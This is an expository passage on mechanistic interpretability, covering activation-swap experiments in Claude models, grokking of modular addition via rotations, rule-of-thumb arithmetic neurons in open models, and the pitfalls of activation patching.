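In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made this change in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Neurons, the units that make up a layer, usually take part in several unrelated jobs, so the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate the first. The second model uses 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers used it to diagram how features led to the answer, then tested the diagram by changing the same features in the original model.

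Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and found features for Dallas, Texas, capitals in general and the output "Austin". When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", although the prompt had not changed.

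A model with only a direct link from Dallas to Austin should have kept answering "Austin" after the swap, so the representation of the state affects the answer. But Lindsey and colleagues also found signs of a direct route alongside the two-step one. The swap was strong enough to override the direct route, and it does not show how much each route normally contributes. They say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are successes. The Dallas result shows that two-step processing occurs in this model, but not how often.

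Gurnee and colleagues (2026) made similar swaps on a larger scale in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they computed the pattern of activation that, averaged over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to use that word at some later point. If an activation *h* contains an amount *c*₁ of pattern *v*₁ and *c*₂ of pattern *v*₂, the swap exchanges the amounts:

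*h*′ = *h* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*v*₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)*v*₂.

This test replaces one pattern in a model's activation and leaves everything else the same. One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The pattern for "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and replacing it with the pattern for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Finding the spider pattern without swapping it would not have shown that the model used it to produce the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares such a pattern to a scoreboard, which may track a game without affecting it.

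On 50 two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The swap might have changed the answer directly, if the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8". To check, the researchers also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer did, which is consistent with the model computing the animal before the number of legs.

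The researchers also made the same swap in questions that use a concept in different ways. Exchanging France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. If the model had a separate stored link for each kind of question, one swap would be unlikely to change all three answers. But across countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 such swaps worked. Swaps of countries worked best, and swaps of number words worked poorly.

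Another experiment found that the model used the language of a passage through two separate routes. Researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped the model's internal patterns for Spanish and French. The model then said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A tester who tried only the continuation would have wrongly concluded that the pattern had no influence.

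### Addition on a circle

In a very small network, researchers can work out nearly the whole mechanism. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 100 + 50 = 37, because 150 is 37 past a full circuit. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions and tested it on the rest.

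The network soon got every training question right but did badly on new questions. Its accuracy on new questions climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this late jump *grokking*.

The finished network turns each number into a rotation. At the simplest setting, 100 becomes 100/113 of a full turn and 50 becomes 50/113. Together they make 150/113 of a turn, which ends at the same place as 37/113, so the circle takes care of the wrapping round. The network represents a rotation by its sine and cosine and combines two of them with school trigonometry:

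cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how fast the rotation runs. It then gives each possible answer *c* a score made up of terms of the form cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reach their maximum of 1 when *c* is right.

The main network used five speeds, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single speed would leave some wrong answers nearly tied with the right one. With *k* = 14 alone, the right answer scores 1 and an answer off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 falls just short of a full circuit. If all five terms count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

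Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the mechanism. They measured the model's performance by its loss, which is close to 0 when the model gives the right answer a probability close to 1, and about 4.7 when it gives all 113 answers equal probability. Removing any one of the five speeds from the output raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it from 0.00000024 to 0.00000007, so the rest of the output had been making the predictions slightly worse.

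They then made the same deletions at earlier stages of training. They expected stored answers to be spread over all the speeds, so deleting the five would do little damage to those answers but would cripple the rotation method.

| Passes through the data | Loss on new questions | Loss on training questions with the five speeds removed | Loss with only the five speeds kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
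| 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Begins to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

In the middle stage, the network's ordinary loss stayed flat on both training and new questions, but its success on the training questions came to depend less on stored answers and more on rotation. A tester who saw only the outputs would have missed this change, because the network kept succeeding on familiar questions and failing on new ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the late jump to noise from the stored answers, which swamped the rotation method already in place until training removed those answers.

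That removal depended on *weight decay*, which keeps pushing the network's adjustable numbers towards zero during training. The rotation method needs smaller numbers than a stored list does. Without weight decay or something similar, the network never learned to generalise.

The analysis relied on hindsight, since Nanda and colleagues took the five speeds from the finished network and then looked for them in earlier versions. It also doesn't necessarily apply to other networks that give the same answers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) found the rotation method in a network with a different design, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which different training settings led to different mechanisms for the same task.

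### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

General language models seem to do ordinary arithmetic less tidily. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3 on bare sums such as "226 − 68 =". They patched in activations from unrelated sums to find which components affected the answer. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the right answer's score. About 200 neurons, or 1.5%, in each of the later layers were enough.

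Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when a number in the question is even or falls in a certain range. Together, such rules could produce an exact answer. In an invented example, if one neuron raised the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those of numbers ending in 8, and a third those of numbers from 140 to 165, only 158 would gain from all three.

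Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to rules of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on the sums it covered fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, while accuracy on other sums fell less. The model still answered many of the covered sums correctly because other rules favoured the right answer. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from rules that did not apply.

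They also looked at why the model got some sums wrong. On average, more neurons were associated with these sums than with the ones it got right, but their combined push towards the correct number was a little weaker. This differed slightly from their earlier suspicion that too few rules covered the sums it got wrong.

In Pythia-6.9B, the rules built up gradually during training, with no sign that they replaced another method. But the earliest version examined was already fairly good at arithmetic, so the researchers could have missed an earlier period when it stored answers. They also chose the categories of rule after looking at the neurons, and counted a neuron as a match when the overlap exceeded 60%, so there might be a more compact description that they didn't look for. These models also read a number such as 226 as a single unit, and models that read one digit at a time could have learned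 to carry digits as people do.

In a newer experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent in that order in successive layers, and patching confirmed that the order mattered to the computation. The model therefore carries out the steps in sequence, but it could still use a collection of narrow rules for each step, such as getting from 4 + 17 to 21.

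### Between a stored list and a general method

The rule for results from 150 to 180 covers about 25,900 different subtractions of numbers up to 1,000. A model that relies on such rules need not have seen each of those subtractions, so in that sense it has not memorised them, even though Nikankin and colleagues call the rules themselves memorised. Each rule is not quite a shortcut either. This one correctly places the result of 226 − 68 between 150 and 180, though it doesn't give the exact result.

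A large enough collection of such rules could still amount to understanding in the testable sense, but it is hard to know where it stops working. The rotation method uses one formula for all 12,769 questions, so someone who has confirmed it can predict how the network will behave on a question nobody has tried. With a collection of rules, success on 226 − 68 is weaker evidence about 227 − 68 because a slightly different set of neurons responds, so a tester has to sample questions more widely.

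Still, the contrast is partly one of degree. Each speed in the rotation method also gives only an incomplete hint, and it takes all five to identify the answer. They count as a single method because one short formula describes them all.

Memorisation and general processing can also occur in the same answer. In the two-step route from Dallas to Austin, the model uses two facts it must have learned from text, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, but the way it combines them may be general. Changing a variable inside the model can separate the facts from the combination. It could also check diagnoses based on outputs alone, such as the suggestion by Długosz and colleagues that phi-2 sets up problems correctly but miscalculates. Showing which texts a fact came from still requires control of the training data.

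### When an internal change misleads

A patched model may be in a state that no ordinary text would produce. After the California swap, part of the model is processing Dallas and another part California. When Lindsey and colleagues tried replacements that were not American states, they had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer. Gurnee and colleagues raised the number of successful swaps from 76 to 101 out of 192 by doubling the strength of the swaps. The stronger a swap has to be, the weaker the evidence it gives of how the model normally answers. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer copying activations from a real run to setting them to zero, partly because the copied values tend to keep the model closer to its usual states.

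A patch that breaks the model can also look successful. Testers often measure a patch by the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one. A damaging patch may lower the wrong answer's score more than the right answer's, which increases the difference. Looking at the two scores separately would reveal this.

Removing a component may have little effect because others compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup components that do a job only when the usual one is missing, and cite a study in which these backups made up for about 70% of the loss. At that rate, removing a component that adds 10 points to the right answer's score would lower the score by only 3. Someone testing for memorisation could switch off the source of a stored answer, see the model give the same answer, and wrongly conclude that the model had worked it out.

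A single factor may also be spread over many values. Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it. The part that matched their word patterns made up only 10% to 15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it redirected 61% of the answers. Swapping the rest redirected 28%, which fell to 6% when they held the word patterns fixed. A part's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much it affects the answers.

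Failed swaps are harder to interpret than successful ones. If replacing spider with ant had left the answer at 8, the model might have had a direct link from webs to eight legs, or it might have represented the spider in a form that the word patterns missed. The method covers only concepts that the model can write as a single unit of text, and Gurnee and colleagues expect this to explain some of their failures. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers. Anthropic could make these swaps because it owns the Claude models, but outsiders have to use models that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *J-Space* does this to reproduce a small example of the method.
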